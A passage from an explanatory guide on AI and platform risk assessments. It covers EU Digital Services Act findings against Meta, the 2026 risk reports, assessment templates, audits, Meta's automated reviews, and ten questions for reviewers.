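The Commission made similar criticisms of Meta on 3 December 2026. It found that millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had been shown billions of times in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had not properly assessed how severe or probable the risk was. It had also paid too little attention to tactics that scammers use repeatedly, such as AI-generated images of public figures who appear to have made money from an investment.

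The Commission also looked at how the assessments had changed over time. Meta had identified the risk, but the risk remained largely unchanged through the company's first four annual reports. A risk can stay the same for good reasons, such as criminals adapting as fast as the company does, but the reports should then explain what the company tried, why it did not work and what it will try next. A reviewer who reads only the latest report cannot notice this lack of change, so it helps to compare reports from two or three years.

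ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026) reports that Meta "firmly" rejected the findings. Meta said that in the past year it had removed 159 million advertisements and 16 million accounts linked to criminal scams, and that it verifies advertisers and uses AI to detect fake celebrities. Nobody can judge how well the removals worked without knowing how many scams remained. The 159 million advertisements would be 94% of the total if Meta had missed 10 million, but only half if it had missed as many as it removed.

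The criticisms apply just as well to a chatbot or a drafting tool, although neither case is about a text generator. Neither company has yet had a final decision against it.

### The 2026 risk reports

The largest platforms began publishing their 2026 risk reports in late November. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) searched these reports with an AI tool they had built for the purpose. They warn that the tool matches exact words and can miss passages, and that some companies had not yet published their reports.

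In 2025, most companies treated AI as an emerging threat. A year later, they considered generative AI in connection with almost every kind of harm. Google added the risks that people turn to AI when thinking about suicide and that they form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. AliExpress, a Chinese marketplace, reported that AI had made fake reviews harder to distinguish from real ones. The reply drafter could add to this problem, since a feature that writes convincing messages could also write convincing reviews.

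More mentions of AI do not necessarily make an assessment better. X, whose earlier reports left out Grok, now acknowledges that AI features can make fake intimate images cheaper to produce. But according to Scott and Jahangir, it treats this mostly as a problem of images that people make elsewhere and bring to X. This emphasis is strange because X is under investigation over images from its own chatbot. TikTok reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically, but it was unclear what share of all AI-generated videos this was.

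The reports describe how companies handle the risks that the law lists. They do not establish whether people are safe, so a company can write a thorough report about a product that is still dangerous.

### What readers need from the document

Snap's revised assessment passed because the company explained its ratings, and 50 pages of general remarks would not have helped. Boardman's advice to companies after the case, that "longer is better" when assessing risks, is therefore only partly right. A longer document is also harder to use for a director who has 20 minutes to read it before a meeting.

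*Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) describes a template developed with 14 people who build AI and 6 who specialise in compliance. The researchers based it on the EU AI Act, NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, then used it to write a report on an AI meeting assistant. Eight practitioners from one large technology company and 5 compliance experts examined that report. These participants found that it contained the information an assessment needs, and expected the template to be useful during design as well as before release. This is evidence that the template is usable, though it comes from only 13 people and one example report, and all the practitioners worked at the same company. The researchers did not test whether the template helps anyone find more harms or make better decisions.

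In *Impact Assessment Card* (August 2025), the same researchers condensed an assessment into a card, using ideas from focus groups with 12 people. They then asked 235 people, including developers, compliance experts and members of the US public, to write an email supporting or opposing a proposed AI system. Some worked from the card and others from a full report. In all three groups, people with the card finished faster and wrote better emails.

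This is good evidence that a short summary helps people understand and argue about an AI system. But a card can convey a mistake as efficiently as a fact. If Snap had put its ratings on one, readers would have learned the wrong rating for teenagers more quickly, although someone might have noticed the error sooner. The reply drafter's team could put a one-page summary in front of the full assessment, with a page reference for each risk. The people who decide on release would read the summary, and a reviewer would check it against the evidence.

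### Companies that assess themselves

Even a well-documented assessment involves a conflict of interest. The company that wants to launch the product decides what the assessment covers, rates the risks, and usually keeps most of the assessment private. There are four common replies to this objection, and each is partly convincing.

The Digital Services Act requires the largest services to pay for an independent audit every year. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, auditors examined 19 services in the first year, and all but one of the reports contained negative conclusions. These conclusions can concern any duty in the law, so not all of them are about risk assessments.

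However, an auditor cannot make a company change. FTI Consulting rejected Pornhub's reasons for not checking ages across its site and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for a second year, but Pornhub again refused to introduce the checks. FTI was also fairly critical of X, including on matters the Commission was investigating. X then replaced FTI with BDO, as described in DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). Companies may have good reasons to change auditors, but a company has less to fear from an auditor's criticism if it can hire a different one.

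*Access by regulators.* A regulator with legal powers can demand documents that a company would rather keep private, as happened with Snap. The Commission's work on TikTok was stronger still, because investigators could test whether the safeguards worked. Such investigations are slow and expensive, and most companies will never face one. Officials spent two and a half years developing their methods for testing platforms.

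Publishing an assessment lets outsiders find errors that the company overlooked or preferred to ignore. Isola could criticise TikTok's ratings only because the company had to publish them. According to *Five critical lessons from three years of DSA risk assessments* (2026), a brief from the European non-profit ECNL, properly done assessments would let civil society groups do their own analysis. But companies do not have to publish a DPIA. The public knows about Snap's only because the ICO described it, and the published decision leaves out details such as the number of users. Officials also redacted the table of harms in New Zealand's GovGPT form.

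A company that writes down a serious risk and ignores it gives regulators and courts evidence against it. The Commission used Meta's own reports to argue that the company had failed to learn from experience. The threat of liability should encourage companies to act on what they find, but it can also encourage them to write less. An employee who has seen Snap investigated over the word "high" may write "medium" instead, or describe the risk too vaguely to be useful.

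Regulators can reduce that temptation by treating a missing or empty assessment more severely than an honest one. In Snap's case, the company paid no fine and My AI stayed available throughout. The law firm Slaughter and May worries that the case could increase the temptation, and that companies will comply only if the regulator intervenes. It adds that Snap had raised My AI with the ICO first, so the outcome may have rewarded openness. In *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), ICO executive Stephen Almond called the case a "warning shot for industry" and said the regulator was prepared to use fines.

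All four replies apply to very large platforms, so they justify some trust in those platforms' assessments. They justify much less trust in an assessment by a company like the reply drafter's marketplace. If the company is too small for the Digital Services Act's strictest duties, it doesn't have to undergo an audit or publish a report, and a regulator will probably ask for its documents only after something has gone wrong. Besides letting someone outside the product team refuse approval, the company could pay a consumer organisation to read the assessment once a year and let that organisation publish its criticisms.

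### Automated reviews at Meta

Large companies may rely less on human reviewers in future. In May 2025 the US broadcaster NPR, which had seen internal documents, reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* that Meta intended to automate up to 90% of its product risk reviews. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision, listing risks and requirements to meet before launch.

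Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would still use human experts for new and complex issues. But NPR reported that the documents showed Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. In October 2025 Business Insider reported that Meta was cutting jobs in its risk organisation as automated reviews replaced manual ones.

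Software applies rules consistently and can check every document for missing fields or contradictory ratings. Boardman thinks language models could make data protection impact assessments better and cheaper, particularly where the author has to explain the reasoning or summarise public concerns. Most product changes are minor, and automating the review of changes such as new button colours would give specialists more time to assess products such as chatbots.

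The software depends on what the product team tells it. If the reply drafter's manager forgets to mention complaints, an instant review will probably miss the false refund too. A company should therefore check whether its software sends the right cases to people. Suppose the software approves 12,000 changes automatically in a year, and specialists re-examine 300 at random. If they find none that needed a human review, the share of such cases is probably below 1%, which could still mean up to 120 a year. The specialists should also look separately at features for children and features that generate text, because a random sample may contain very few of either.

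### Whether assessments change products

There is little research on whether impact assessments make AI products safer. The experiments on finding harms and on report formats did not measure this, and a team can write an excellent list of harms and still launch the product unchanged.

Snap's case offers some evidence that an assessment can lead to changes. After the preliminary notice, the company rewrote the notice that users see and gave parents a way to switch My AI off. But a regulator was threatening to stop the feature in the UK, and that threat may have prompted the changes more than the assessment did. It is also unknown whether the changes reduced harm.

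A company could find out more by comparing similar features that received light and full assessments, although riskier features usually get full assessments and would be expected to cause more trouble. Testing individual safeguards is easier, since the company can give them to some users and not others, but withholding a safeguard can be seriously wrong when the danger is grave. TikTok withheld measures against repeated harmful videos from a control group of about 10% of its users, according to a Bloomberg report that Martin describes. The group included a 16-year-old who took his own life after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide.

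A log of what each assessment changed avoids this danger. For the reply drafter, the log would include hiding the button in conversations about rooms and jobs, adding the item's listing to what the model receives, and delaying the Spanish version. If a company completes 40 assessments in a year and none changes anything, either its teams design unusually well or the assessments are a formality.

### Ten questions for a reviewer

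A reviewer with an afternoon could start with these questions and send the assessment back if the team lacks a good answer to any question about a severe harm.

1. Does the description match the product? Open the app and look for every safeguard on the list, since someone may have removed one.
2. Who could suffer without ever using the feature? For the reply drafter, this has to include the buyer and the people who live with her.
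3. Could a stranger write a test from each harm statement?
4. Does each severe harm have its own rating, with reasons, and a separate one for children where they are at greater risk?
5. What evidence supports each likelihood? Ask how many cases the team tested, in which languages, and who wrote them.
6. Does the evidence for a safeguard measure the harm it should reduce? The number of drafts a filter blocked does not show how many bad ones got through.
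7. Which safeguards did the team reject, and why? If it considered only the ones it chose, it may have started with the answer.
8. What has changed since the previous version? A serious risk with the same wording and rating three years running needs an explanation.
9. Who accepted the remaining risk? Ask that person to name the worst item on the register without looking.
10. Which test result would have stopped the release, and did the team write it down before testing began?
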